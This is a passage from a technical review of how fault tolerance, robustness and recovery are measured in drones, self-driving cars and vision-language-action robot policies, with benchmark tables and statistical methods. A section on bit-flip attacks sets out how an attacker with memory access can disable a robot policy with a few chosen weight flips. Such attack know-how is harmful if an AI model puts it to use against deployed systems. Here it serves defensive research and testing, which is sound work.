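The same kind of fault caused a drop of 2.7 points on the open farm and 9.7 points among dense obstacles, where a detour is more likely to end in a collision. A figure for a drone's fault tolerance therefore means little without a description of where the drone flew.

Hsiao and colleagues state that the simpler detector recovers up to 89.6% of failures. That figure comes from its best environment, the one with sparse obstacles, where it regained 6.0 of the 6.7 points lost from the success rate. Among dense obstacles it regained 79% of the loss, and the autoencoder regained 97%. Both detectors clearly work, but the evidence that the autoencoder saves more missions is weaker, since the difference among dense obstacles is five flights in 300. The autoencoder did have the advantage in flight time, and it added at most 0.0062% to the computing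 time, against 2.22% for the simpler detector. It adds less because it repeats only the control step, which takes half a millisecond, while repeating a map update takes 289 milliseconds.

Flight time is a flawed score here because Hsiao and colleagues counted only successful flights, so crashes don't affect it. Among dense obstacles, the worst successful flight took 93.3% longer than normal.

Both detectors also rely on the fault being transient. When the stage recomputes its answer, the flipped bit is gone and the new answer is right. If a bit were permanently stuck, the new answer could be just as wrong as the first.

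### Twenty-two disturbances for a robot arm

Testers of vision-language-action models disturb the model's inputs, its outputs and the scene around the robot, because these models have no waypoints or maps to corrupt. Most of this work builds on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a wine bottle on a rack. The best models complete well over 90% of these tasks without disturbances, so the ordinary score is nearly useless for telling them apart.

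*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied 22 disturbances to 40 LIBERO tasks and seven models, and grouped the disturbances by the channel through which they enter. One channel is *proprioception*, the robot's measurements of its own joint angles and gripper position.

| Channel | Disturbances | Average retained success |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | Sensor noise, motion blur, defocus, JPEG compression, brightness, shadow, splashes on the lens, occlusion, camera shake, shifted camera | 55.4% |
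| Language | Paraphrase, ambiguous instruction, distracting extra clauses, typing errors | 56.4% |
| Proprioception | Noise in joint angles, noise in gripper position, missing readings | 54.0% |
| Action | Noise in commands, delayed commands, dropped commands | 60.8% |
| Environment | Changed friction and weight of objects, extra objects | 73.8% |

Each disturbance has three severities. For example, commands arrive one, three or five steps late, and the patch that hides part of the camera image covers 10%, 20% or 40% of it. Chen and colleagues ran every combination of task, disturbance and severity with five random seeds, which fix the starting arrangement of the objects. With 40 tasks and 22 disturbances, this gives 40 × 22 × 3 × 5 = 13,200 disturbed runs for each model. Another 200 runs per model, one for each task and seed, had no disturbance and served as the reference. The total for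 all seven models is 93,800 runs. Each disturbed run has only one disturbance, so a difference from the reference is easier to trace to its cause.

The main score is retained success. For π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, it is

62.68% / 97.00% = 64.62%

so the model kept a little under two thirds of its normal performance. The full results are:

| Model | Undisturbed | Disturbed | Retained success |
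|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.00% | 62.68% | 64.62% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.50% | 59.50% | 62.30% |
| CogACT | 94.00% | 58.33% | 62.06% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.00% | 57.38% | 60.40% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.50% | 48.64% | 52.58% |
| AVA-VLA | 95.00% | 49.67% | 52.29% |
| UniVLA | 79.00% | 39.68% | 50.23% |

Success rates range from 79% to 97% without disturbances and from 39.68% to 62.68% with them. GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA tie without disturbances but differ by almost eight percentage points with them. CogACT does slightly worse than AVA-VLA without disturbances and clearly better with them.

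The overall score weights all 22 disturbances equally, so the ten vision disturbances make up 45% of it and the environment disturbances only 9%. The separate results are more useful to someone whose robot has a good camera but a poor network connection. Averaged over all models, hiding part of the image did the most harm (32.7% of success retained), followed by noise in the gripper position (39.1%), while extra objects on the table did the least (78.0%). Some averages hide large differences between models. Under motion blur, one model retained 69% of its success and another 2%.

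### The shape of the decline

Two models with the same average can decline in quite different ways as the severity rises. These are success rates from LIBERO-MOR:

| Model and disturbance | None | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, motion blur | 97.0% | 65.0% | 34.5% | 0.5% |
| TBD-VLA, motion blur | 95.5% | 65.5% | 66.5% | 64.5% |
| TBD-VLA, missing proprioception | 95.5% | 68.0% | 39.5% | 0.5% |
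| π0.5, delayed commands | 97.0% | 72.5% | 63.5% | 35.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, distracting clauses | 92.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| π0.5, extra objects | 97.0% | 75.5% | 82.0% | 93.0% |

π0.5's performance collapses under motion blur, while TBD-VLA loses 30 points at the mildest level and no more as the blur gets stronger. TBD-VLA's performance collapses when its proprioception fails. All seven models get steadily worse as commands arrive later. OpenVLA-OFT fails almost every task once a single irrelevant clause is added to the instruction, so testing it with longer or more clauses can't show anything further.

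The last row of the table is hard to explain. π0.5 loses more than 21 points when one extra object is added, but only four when five are added. The whole mild column is odd. π0.5 loses at least 21 points under the mildest version of each of the 22 disturbances, including JPEG compression at quality 90, which a person would hardly notice, and an error of about half a degree in the joint angles. The other models show similar losses.

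Other tests on the same tasks suggest that these models are not that delicate. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the older model π0 succeeds in 96.0% of undisturbed trials, 93.7% with motion blur and 94.3% with changed lighting. The way LIBERO-MOR handles its disturbed runs may therefore lower the success rate by itself. Running the disturbance code at zero strength would show whether it does. Until someone does this, comparisons between disturbances or between models are safer to rely on than the absolute losses, which may be too large.

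Chen and colleagues attribute small reversals between severities to chance or to incidental effects on the robot's path. Each success rate in the table comes from 200 runs, so this explanation is reasonable for a difference of one or two points but poor for a rise from 75.5% to 93.0%.

### Moved cameras and ignored instructions

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same tasks and finds different weak points. It varies seven things: the layout of objects, the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the light, the background and the noise in the image. It has 10,030 tasks in five levels of difficulty, which are based on how well four existing models did on each task rather than on the physical strength of the change. "Level 5" therefore means "hard for the models of 2025", and the same tasks could be easy for a newer model.

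Moving the camera or the arm's starting position lowered success rates the most. π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera moved and to 6.6% when the arm started elsewhere. A second camera on the robot's wrist greatly reduced the effect of moving the main one. With the main camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of trials with the wrist camera and 16.8% without it. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera entirely, three models with wrist cameras still completed between 43% and 67% of their tasks. A wrist camera moves with the gripper, so its view of the object stays much the same when the rest of the scene changes.

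Training on more varied data helped with some changes much more than others. Fei and colleagues generated over 20,000 successful demonstrations in varied conditions and trained OpenVLA-OFT on them. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success from a new starting position rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The demonstrations had the same kinds of variation as the test, so the results don't show how the model would cope with a change that was missing from its training. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the same kinds of image corruption used in a test.

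Rewording the instruction had little effect on most models. To find out why, Fei and colleagues gave some models no instruction at all. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on tasks that involve picking out an object, and did much worse only on long tasks. They then kept the scene but changed both the instruction and the goal, for example from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce. Success dropped almost to zero, and the robot tended to reach for the original object. The model had learned which movement belongs to which scene, so the wording of the instruction hardly mattered.

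In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) encountered the same problem with a different simulator. Their suite has 28 tasks for one or two arms and 19 disturbances, with 200 trials for every combination. They compared π0.5 with ACT, a much smaller model that they trained only on demonstrations of these tasks. Rewording the instruction changed ACT's success rate by less than 1%. Omitting it or replacing it with random words or another task's instruction also had almost no effect. With two arms, π0.5 lost 64% of its success when the instruction was reworded, 72% without an instruction, 88% with another task's instruction and 91% with random words.

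Retained success rewards a robot for ignoring a new instruction in this test, because the success check still looks for the original task. A robot told to open a drawer passes if it keeps stacking cubes and fails if it obeys. By this measure, ACT is far more robust to language than π0.5. Fei and colleagues avoided the problem by changing the goal together with the instruction. A language test needs to check that behaviour stays the same when only the wording changes, and that it changes to match when the meaning does.

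The two LIBERO-based suites also disagree about OpenVLA-OFT. Chen and colleagues report that it fails when one irrelevant clause is added to its instruction, which should not happen to a model that makes little use of the instruction. Fei and colleagues measured a success rate of 81.5% with rewritten instructions, some of which contained irrelevant context. The format of the added clauses may explain the difference, and Chen and colleagues name instruction formatting as something to investigate.

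*Colosseum V2* also tests robustness to visual changes, where pre-training on large amounts of data seems to help. These changes reduced ACT's success rate by about 29% on average, and that of the pre-trained π0.5 by 8% to 10%. But ACT did better in undisturbed conditions, completing 29.2% of one-arm tasks and 44.5% of two-arm tasks, against 21.2% and 12.6% for π0.5. Percentage changes are unstable when success rates are this low, so Morgan and colleagues left tasks with an undisturbed success rate below 10% out of their averages. The two models were also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training.

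### Are commands the weakest channel?

Each of these suites singles out a different weakness:

| Suite | Disturbances | Most harmful |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-MOR | 22 in five channels | Occlusion, noise in the gripper position |
| LIBERO-Plus | Seven kinds of change | Moved camera, new starting position of the arm |
| RobustVLA | 17 in four channels | Corrupted commands |
| Colosseum V2 | 19, including all at once | Wrong or missing instructions (π0.5), new starting poses of objects |

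The sharpest disagreement is over how fragile the action channel is. Guo and colleagues conclude that it is the most fragile channel. In their tests, π0's average success rate was 44% with disturbed actions, 63% with disturbed observations, 75% with a disturbed environment and 81% with disturbed instructions. In LIBERO-MOR, action is the second most robust of five channels.

Guo and colleagues have a plausible explanation. A VLA model usually learns from a fixed set of demonstrations, nearly all of them successful. A wrong movement takes the arm to a position that appears in none of them, where the model's next command is likely to be wrong too. In theory, the error can grow with the square of the task's length, so doubling the length can quadruple the error. A model that practises in a simulator makes mistakes during training and can learn to correct them, and its error grows only in proportion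 to the task's length.

LIBERO-MOR doesn't refute this, because "action" covers different things in the two suites. Guo and colleagues altered the commands with two kinds of random noise, a constant bias, random flips and sudden spikes. Random errors partly cancel out from one step to the next, and the next camera image lets the model try to correct what remains, but a bias pushes the arm the same way at every step. π0 succeeded in 63.5% of trials with one kind of noise but in only 23.0% with the bias. Chen and colleagues tested noise, delays and dropped commands, but not a constant bias. Average retained success was about 65%, 48% and 70%, respectively. If they had tested only delays, action would have been their most fragile channel.

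How a benchmark labels its disturbances also affects the scores. Guo and colleagues count an external force on the arm as a disturbance of the environment, although they apply it to the model's output, and π0 succeeded in only 37.1% of those trials. If that test moved to the action channel, the average for the environment would rise from 75% to 94%. They also have no proprioception channel, which is the most fragile one in LIBERO-MOR. The "action" disturbances in *Colosseum V2* change the size and starting pose of the objects rather than the commands, and a larger object is sometimes easier to pick up.

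The suites also scale severity differently. Guo and colleagues express noise as a percentage of the largest value each channel allows. With 2.5% noise in its commands, π0 succeeded 52.4% of the time, and with 5% it failed completely, but it withstood much more noise in its images. These percentages aren't comparable across channels, because a 5% error in every command may be rare in a well-maintained arm, while a 5% error in every pixel is common in a cheap camera. Chen and colleagues chose a separate scale for each disturbance, which doesn't make the channels comparable either.

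Even the same noise value may mean different things in different studies. The 5% level corresponds to a noise value of 0.1, and in LIBERO-MOR π0.5 still succeeded in 68.5% of trials when the noise in its commands had a standard deviation of 0.1. π0.5 is the newer model, but the gap is large, and some of it probably comes from how the two teams define and apply the noise.

So there is no good evidence yet that any one channel is the weakest. To rank them fairly, testers would need to know how often faults of each kind and strength occur on working robots, and none of these suites has that data. The results for particular disturbances are more useful. Delayed or biased commands are dangerous for these models, and dropping up to a fifth of the commands is much less dangerous.

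Protecting one channel may not protect the others. Guo and colleagues tested BYOVLA, a method that finds distracting regions in the camera image and paints over them. It raised success by an average of 4.0 points under image disturbances but gave no improvement under disturbances in the other channels.

### Two disturbances at once

Robots in use often meet several problems together, such as poor light and a camera that someone has knocked. Fei and colleagues tested whether the harm from pairs of disturbances follows from the harm that each does alone. Let s₀₀ be the success rate without disturbances, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one of them, s₁₁ the rate with both, and S the sum of all four. Their *compositionality gap* is

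Δ = s₁₁/S − [(s₁₀ + s₁₁)/S] × [(s₀₁ + s₁₁)/S]

which simplifies to

Δ = (s₀₀ s₁₁ − s₁₀ s₀₁)/S²

The gap is negative exactly when

s₁₁/s₀₀ < (s₁₀/s₀₀) × (s₀₁/s₀₀)

or, in words, when retained success under both disturbances is lower than the product of the two separate figures. If a robot retains 80% of its success in poor light and 70% with a moved camera, the product is 56%, and a negative gap means that it retains less than that with both.

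Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT under six disturbances, running it 2,000 times with each one alone and with each pair. The success rate for a pair was consistently lower than the product of the two single rates, so multiplying single results overestimates success, at least for this model. LIBERO-MOR applies only one disturbance per run, so its retained success of 50% to 65% can't be used to predict how well a robot will do with a smeared lens and a slow connection at the same time.

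## Searching for the worst case

Testers can learn how a machine handles ordinary disturbances by applying random ones and averaging the results. But they learn little from that average about a failure that occurs once in 10,000 flights or about a deliberate attack. Some researchers therefore search for the disturbances that do the most harm.

Random sampling is also slow when failures are rare. If all 1,000 flights in a 2.8-day batch of drone simulations succeed, the tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3% (roughly 3/n for n runs without a failure). To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 failure at least once, the tester would need about 30,000 flights, or 83 days of simulation.

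### Testing fewer bits

One way to save time is to infer the results of many tests from a few. *BinFI* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) looks for the *critical bits* in machine-learning programs, which are the bits that make the output wrong when flipped. Random injection is good for estimating how common these bits are, but it can't produce a full list of them.

The tool BinFI relies on *monotonicity*, meaning that a larger error going into a calculation produces an error at least as large coming out. For any number inside a network, BinFI first searches the bits that are currently 0. Flipping a higher bit changes the number more, so if flipping one of these bits makes the output wrong, flipping any higher one should too. A boundary should therefore separate the critical bits, whose flips make the output wrong, from the harmless ones below them. BinFI finds this boundary by testing the middle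 bit, discarding the half that no longer needs testing, and repeating. With 15 such bits there are 16 possible boundaries, and four tests find the right one. The bits that are currently 1 need their own search, because flipping them changes the number in the opposite direction.

Real networks are only approximately monotonic, but the method still works well. Across eight machine-learning programs, BinFI found 99.56% of the critical bits with about 20% of the computation needed to test every bit. Testing a random fifth of the bits would find a fifth of the critical ones on average. However, BinFI judges whether a bit is critical by the output of one program, so a bit on its list might never cause a crash.

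*Two-phase injection* starts with a calculation that takes little compute, then runs only the tests that the calculation can't replace. In *Characterizing and Improving Resilience of Accelerators to Memory Errors in Autonomous Robots*, Shah, Xue and colleagues developed a version for chips that plan a robot's movements. They found that a flipped bit is more likely to cause a safety violation if it exposes a larger surface area of the physical space around the robot. The first phase calculates this "collision exposure factor" for every bit, without reference to any particular surroundings. In the second phase, the tester injects faults into a small set of bits with different factors and uses the results to estimate the danger of the rest. The method took 23,000 times fewer injections than testing every bit.

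### DriveFI

For a whole car, the moment of the fault matters as much as its location, so the list of possible faults is much longer. DriveFI, which Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, presented, searches for the combinations of fault and moment that endanger the car. It uses a safety margin

δ = d_safe − d_stop

where d_safe is how far the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop. A fault is critical if δ is positive without the fault and zero or negative with it.

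In one of their examples, a car is accelerating on a highway at 33.5 metres per second when another car starts to move into its lane, which cuts δ from 20 metres to 2. If a fault then raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, the car can no longer stop in time. The same fault would probably have been harmless a few seconds earlier.

To find such moments without simulating them all, DriveFI uses a *Bayesian network*, a set of variables linked by probabilities. The links follow the flow of data through the driving software, for example from the planner's throttle request to the actual throttle command. Jha and colleagues trained the network on simulated drives with and without random faults. The search then has four steps:

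1. Simulate a drive without faults and record every variable in every frame.
2. For one frame, set one variable to a faulty value and cut its links to whatever normally determines it.
3. Calculate the car's most likely speed and direction one step later, and from these the new stopping distance and δ.
4. If δ is now zero or negative, put the fault on the list for full simulation.

Steps 2 and 3 need no simulator, so DriveFI can repeat them for every fault in every frame.

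Jha and colleagues applied this search to Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. They used 41 types of fault, such as full throttle or an obstacle that vanishes from the software's view, in three drives of 2,400 frames each. In under four hours, DriveFI listed 561 critical faults. When they simulated these, 460 (82%) caused a hazard, meaning the car came within a metre of an obstacle or left its lane. The hazards came from 68 of the 7,200 frames, typically when the software first detected a pedestrian or when the car began to brake. One drive had no critical frames because there was no vehicle ahead of or behind the car.

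The reported 3,690-fold speed-up, which is 615 days divided by four hours, overstates the method's advantage. Simulating every fault in one drive would take 615 days, but the four hours exclude both the random injections used to train the network and about 54 hours spent simulating the 561 faults.

A comparison with random sampling is more useful. The search found 460 hazards in about 58 hours, including simulation, or eight an hour. The full list for the three drives has 295,200 faults, so random sampling would hit one of those 460 about once in 640 runs, or once every four days at nine minutes a run. By this measure, the search is still about 760 times as fast, though the true advantage is smaller if the list contains hazards that the network missed.

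Jha and colleagues also report that 5,000 random injections over several weeks produced no hazard, but the faults were different, so this result is not directly comparable with the previous one. In 2,400 random runs, they flipped bits in the graphics processor while NVIDIA's driving software drove the car through other scenarios. Only 1.9% of those flips corrupted a driving command, and the car recovered every time. The software computes a new command many times a second, so a single wrong one rarely lasts long enough to matter.

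### Searching for dangerous traffic

A tester can also leave the hardware and software intact and search for traffic situations that the car handles badly. Suppose another car cuts in ahead. The tester can vary the gap it leaves, its speed, the moment at which it moves and the weather. A search program simulates one version, records the smallest safety margin during the run, and changes the situation in a way that should make the margin smaller next time. If x is the situation and t is time, it looks for the x that minimises

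m(x) = min over t of δ(x, t)

The margin is a better guide than a count of crashes. Most runs end without a crash, so they all count as zero, whereas the margin shows which of them came closer to one. The tester also has to limit what the program may change, or it will soon produce scenarios that no driver could avoid crashing in, such as a car swerving across half a metre ahead.

If 200 of 1,000 runs in such a search end in a crash, the car doesn't have a 20% chance of crashing on the road, because the program deliberately chose dangerous situations. To get a probability, the tester has to give each run a weight that corrects for how often that situation really occurs. This is called *importance sampling*. With N runs, the estimated probability of failure is

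p̂ = (1/N) Σ I(x_i) × p(x_i)/q(x_i)

where I(x_i) is 1 if run i failed and 0 if it didn't, p(x_i) is the probability of that situation on real roads, and q(x_i) is the probability with which the tester drew it.

For example, imagine that one cut-in in 1,000 on real roads is very close. The tester makes half of 1,000 simulated cut-ins very close. Of these 500, 200 end in a crash, while the 500 ordinary ones all end safely. Each close run has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so

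p̂ = (200 × 0.002)/1,000 = 0.0004

or one crash in 2,500 cut-ins. If ordinary cut-ins really are safe, the tester would need about 625,000 runs to get an equally precise figure by sampling cut-ins as they occur on the road.

The method can go badly wrong when the tester misjudges where the danger is. Suppose that one of the ordinary cut-ins had also ended in a crash. Its weight would be 0.999/0.5 = 1.998, and the estimate would rise to

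p̂ = (200 × 0.002 + 1 × 1.998)/1,000 ≈ 0.0024

which is six times as high. That single run would count for about five times as much as the other 200 crashes put together, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on luck.

Importance sampling also requires q to be above zero for every situation that can cause a failure, and the tester has to know both p and q. A program that chooses each test based on the latest near miss usually has no simple q. Its list of failures is useful for fixing the car but can't be turned into a crash rate. Similarly, DriveFI's 460 hazards make up 0.16% of the faults on its list, but that isn't a real-world hazard rate, because the list counts every fault in every frame as equally likely and real faults aren't.

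Some methods sample faults more selectively but still produce a statistical estimate. *TreeFI* (2026) groups faults inside a network by the size of the number they corrupt, because flipping the same bit can do very different damage to different values. It then samples by group, aiming for a stated confidence level and margin of error.

### Chosen bits against random bits

An attack has no obvious value of p, since a capable attacker always picks the most damaging option. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse chosen faults can be than random ones for a robot arm.

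The threat model assumes a strong attacker. The VLA model, whose weights are 8-bit integers, runs on a computer near the robot and may share memory with a program the attacker controls. The memory has no effective error correction. The attacker knows the model's design and all its weights and has a few sample inputs. They can flip one bit in each of a limited number of weights, and the flips persist. They can't change the training, the camera images or the robot's surroundings. The attacker wants the robot to fail at its tasks after as few flips as possible.

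The number of flips depended heavily on how the model generates its actions. OpenVLA picks each part of a movement from a fixed set of values. π0 and π0.5 use *flow matching*, which starts from random numbers and refines them into a movement over several steps. These are results from one group of simulated LIBERO tasks:

| Model | Success without flips | Chosen flips needed for 0% | Success after 300 random flips |
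|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 88% | 3 | 80% |
| π0 | 70% | About 100 | Close to 70% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 300 | 96.7% |

OpenVLA's 80% was a low result, as it averaged 90% over five sets of random flips. On other groups of tasks, one to five chosen flips stopped it completely, and only one was needed on the group with the longest tasks. OpenVLA-OFT, which calculates its movements directly, also failed after a single flip.

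Three chosen flips changed each of OpenVLA's movements only modestly, but the errors built up over about 200 steps. An open-loop test that compared single movements would have badly underestimated the harm. Gao and colleagues did not establish why the flow-matching models withstand more flips.

The number format also affects how well a model tolerates random flips. A flip can change an 8-bit integer weight only by a limited amount, but when Gao and colleagues stored the weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, ten or more random flips produced invalid results. Testing a model's tolerance of random faults in one format therefore doesn't establish its tolerance in another.

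They also tested a real arm with six joints, which had to place a block in a bowl. It ran a version of π0.5 trained on real data, and each condition had 20 trials:

| Condition | Successes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 14 of 20 | 46% to 88% |
| 100 random flips | 16 of 20 | 56% to 94% |
| 100 chosen flips | 0 of 20 | 0% to 17% |

The robot's two extra successes in 20 trials with random flips could easily be chance. The difference between random and chosen flips is far too large to be chance. However, the random flips were spread over different parts of the network and different bit positions than the chosen ones, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the harm came from picking exact weights and how much from concentrating the flips in a sensitive area.

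In this experiment, a collaborator imitated the bit flips by changing the weights in software, without attacking the robot's memory. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier attack on graphics memory that produced eight flips, so one to five is at least a realistic number, although an attacker may not be able to flip the particular bits they want. The researchers do not claim that anyone could produce 100 to 300 flips.

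The search also showed which weights most need protection. When Gao and colleagues used it to choose 3.1% of OpenVLA's weights to protect, then let the attacker search again among the rest, the robot still succeeded in 60% of trials after 100 flips. When they protected a random 3% instead, it succeeded in only 10% of trials after three flips. Protecting weights chosen by the search failed on π0, where the attacker could still find damaging flips even after they protected 14% of the part that generates actions.

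### How much depends on the searcher

The main objection to worst-case benchmarks is that the result depends on the search as well as the machine. Gao and colleagues needed about 1,000 flips to stop the π0 model with one search method, and about 100 to stop the same model with a more effective one. The second figure is only the lowest anyone has found so far, and a more skilled attacker might need fewer flips.

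Drone software provides an even sharper example. Taylor, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Avis*, searched for sensor failures that endanger drones running ArduPilot or PX4, two widely used open-source control programs. Their tool, Avis, concentrates on moments when the drone switches from one mode to another, such as from takeoff to following waypoints. They compared it with random injection and with their own implementation of DriveFI's Bayesian method, running each for two hours per simulated mission:

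| Search method | Unsafe scenarios found |
|---|---|
| Avis | 165 |
| Bayesian method with Avis's search order | 70 |
| Random | 5 |
| Bayesian method | 2 |

The Bayesian method, which had done well on cars, did worse than random injection here. A drone reads its sensors thousands of times a second, and the method took about ten seconds to evaluate each possible failure. Taylor and colleagues had it work through neighbouring moments in order, so it covered less than one second of flight in two hours. DriveFI doesn't require that order, and changing it raised the count from 2 to 70. A developer who had used only the original order might have concluded that the drone was nearly faultless.

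Even the improved Bayesian method missed a serious bug in ArduPilot. If the motion sensors fail in the last two metres of a landing, the software tries to fly the drone home using satellite positioning, which doesn't measure height precisely enough that close to the ground, and the drone crashes. The method's training data contained no dangerous landings, so it didn't direct the search there. It also missed a bug in PX4 that appears only when the satellite receiver and the battery sensor both fail, because the drone can handle either failure alone.

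A second objection is that the worst case may be too unlikely to matter. DriveFI's faults set a command or reading to an extreme value at exactly the wrong moment, and Jha and colleagues don't show how often real hardware would do this. They do point out that one of their cases resembles a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. The car ahead changed lanes, Autopilot accelerated, and it recognised the next vehicle too late. The cause was a design problem, not a hardware fault, but the situation did occur. For accidental faults, the objection is a good reason to estimate how likely each discovered failure is before spending money on it. The objection is weaker for attacks, because an attacker can wait for the wrong moment or create it.

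This approach is weakest at comparing machines. If a search finds ten failures in one drone and three in another, the search program may simply suit the first drone better. Replaying the ten failures on both drones would also be unfair, because the program selected them for the first drone's weaknesses. RobustBench reduces this problem for image classifiers by using the same attacks on every network and accepting stronger attacks later. A comparison of drones would need at least the same search program and the same number of runs for each drone. It should count causes as well as failures, since one bug can produce many unsafe scenarios. Taylor and colleagues identified ten previously unknown bugs from the 165 scenarios, and the developers had confirmed two of them.

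A search that finds no failures is also weaker evidence of reliability than a random sample without failures. A tester can put an upper limit on the failure rate after 1,000 successful random flights, but not after 1,000 flights chosen by a search program, because a better program might have found a crash. Testers can judge a search program by running it on known bugs. Taylor and colleagues put five serious old bugs back into the drone software, and Avis found each of them within 21 simulated flights. The Bayesian method found two when it used Avis's search order and none in its original version. Random injection also found none.

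## Measuring recovery after something has gone wrong

Every test described so far starts with a machine in good order, and most score only how the task ends. Such scores can hide a large difference in how well two machines recover. Suppose one robot arm drops its object in 10% of trials and never picks it up again, while another drops it in 40% of trials but recovers three times out of four. Both succeed in 90% of trials. If the objects become slippery and each arm's drop rate rises by 20 percentage points, the first arm's success rate falls to 70%, but the second's falls only to 85%.

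A success rate treats a run with several repaired mistakes the same as a flawless one, and real systems produce both kinds. In *AgentRoboCritic*, Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, as it controlled robots in 12 benchmarks. The model had to state the purpose of each movement so that a judge could mark the movement as successful or failed. Of the successful runs, 49.8% contained at least one failed movement. Across all runs, the model corrected 57.7% of its failed movements before the run ended.

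### Four kinds of resilience and one old measure

In 2015 David Woods, a researcher in resilience engineering, distinguished four meanings of "resilience". *Rebound* is returning to normal after a disruption. *Robustness* is withstanding disturbances. *Graceful extensibility* is stretching instead of suddenly collapsing when a disturbance exceeds what the system can normally handle. *Sustained adaptability* is remaining able to adapt as conditions change over the long run.

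Tests that disturb a whole machine mostly measure robustness, and those that vary the severity of the disturbance also partly measure graceful extensibility. Recovery is what Woods calls rebound. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) scores household robots on these three but leaves out sustained adaptability, which is hard to observe within a single run.

An older engineering measure of rebound adds up the performance that a system loses until someone or something restores it. If Q(t) is performance at time t as a percentage of normal, and the disruption lasts from t₀ to t₁, the loss is

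L = ∫ [100% − Q(t)] dt, from t₀ to t₁

On a graph of performance over time, L is the area of the dip. For example, a warehouse robot might normally move one box a minute. One fault stops it completely, and its speed then rises steadily back to normal over ten minutes. The loss is ½ × 100% × 10 = 5 minutes of normal work, or five boxes. Another fault slows the robot to 80% of its normal speed for an hour. This dip is much shallower, but the loss is 20% × 60 = 12 boxes, more than twice as many.

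This measure suits work done at a steady rate. It is harder to apply to a single task such as putting a cup on a shelf, where an arm that sets the cup down to get a better grip seems to lose progress. For such tasks, researchers either test whether the robot can finish from a disrupted state or count the extra work it does to recover.

### Restarting in the middle of a mistake

If each robot has to recover from its own mistakes, a careful robot and a clumsy one will face different problems. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by resetting the scene in a simulator, replaying the recorded commands that led an earlier run into trouble, and then handing control to the policy under test. The policy gets the original instruction and a full allowance of steps, but no memory of what happened before the handover.

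Li and colleagues built 2,000 disrupted states this way, half in LIBERO and half in RoboTwin, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots. On each platform, 200 states are for testing and 800 for training. All the RoboTwin states come from runs in which a policy failed by itself. Good policies seldom fail on LIBERO, so only 42 of its 200 test states are natural failures. For another 127, they added random shifts to the arm's commands during the first 150 steps, and for the last 31, a person steered the arm into a disrupted state.

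Three people watched each run and marked the point after which it stayed off course. They discarded a natural or randomly shifted run at that point if the policy later corrected itself. Each state then had to pass two filters:

1. Four policies tried to recover from it five times each. Li and colleagues kept the state only if between 2 and 18 of the 20 attempts succeeded.
2. The replay had to put the gripper and the objects within 2 millimetres of their original positions. Otherwise a small difference in contact could leave a cup standing for one policy and lying on its side for another.

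These are the results on LIBERO:

| Policy | Success from the normal start | Success from disrupted states |
|---|---|---|
| UnifoLM | 98.83% | 48.00% |
| Cosmos-Policy | 97.83% | 52.10% |
| Fast-WAM | 96.83% | 54.00% |
| π0.5 | 94.17% | 64.40% |
| Being-H0.5 | 91.67% | 46.80% |
| π0 | 85.17% | 37.80% |

UnifoLM, from the robot maker Unitree, is the best policy from the normal start but fourth from disrupted states, where it trails π0.5 by 16.4 points (95% confidence interval 9.1 to 23.8). Chance is an unlikely explanation for that gap. The size of each policy's drop is less informative, because the first filter removed states from which the screening policies nearly always recovered. UnifoLM's 48% therefore doesn't mean that it would fail to recover from half of its mistakes in everyday use.

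Li and colleagues suggest that π0.5 may benefit from its varied training data and from dividing a task into smaller steps. That explanation doesn't fit the RoboTwin results, where another trained version of π0.5 had the lowest recovery rate of six policies, at 32.6%.

Their comparison with LIBERO-Plus, the suite that moves cameras and rewords instructions, shows that a policy can be more robust to disturbances than another without being measurably better at recovering. Under LIBERO-Plus disturbances, Cosmos-Policy succeeded in 82.2% of trials and Fast-WAM in 51.5%, but from disrupted states the two performed too similarly to rank.

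### A policy's own failures

Taking test states from one policy's failures puts that policy at a disadvantage. For example, two equally good policies, A and B, might each recover from half of all mishaps, though not the same half. If a tester collects 100 of A's mishaps and discards the 50 from which A recovered, A will recover from almost none of the remaining 50 and B from about 25, so B will seem far better.

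The RoboTwin results show this effect clearly. Four of the six policies supplied the test states, and the third column here follows from Li and colleagues' published figures:

| Policy | Recovery from its own failures | Recovery from the others' failures | Success from the normal start |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 17.8% | 54.2% | 54.3% |
| LingBot-VLA | 19.8% | 48.5% | 64.3% |
| SmolVLA | 17.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% |
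| π0.5 | 15.2% | 39.4% | 34.5% |

Three of the four policies do about as well or better when they start from other policies' failures than from the normal start. Their overall recovery scores are lower largely because some of the states come from their own failures. The comparison is rough, since the columns cover different sets of states and part of the task may already be complete in a disrupted state. Including policies' own failures also distorts the ranking, because SmolVLA supplied 83 of the 200 states, while LingBot-VA and Fast-WAM, which ranked first and third, supplied none.

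The low figures in the second column are still useful to an engineer because they suggest that a stuck policy tends to stay stuck when it simply tries again. For each of the four sources, the most successful other policy recovered in between 58% and 70% of the same states.

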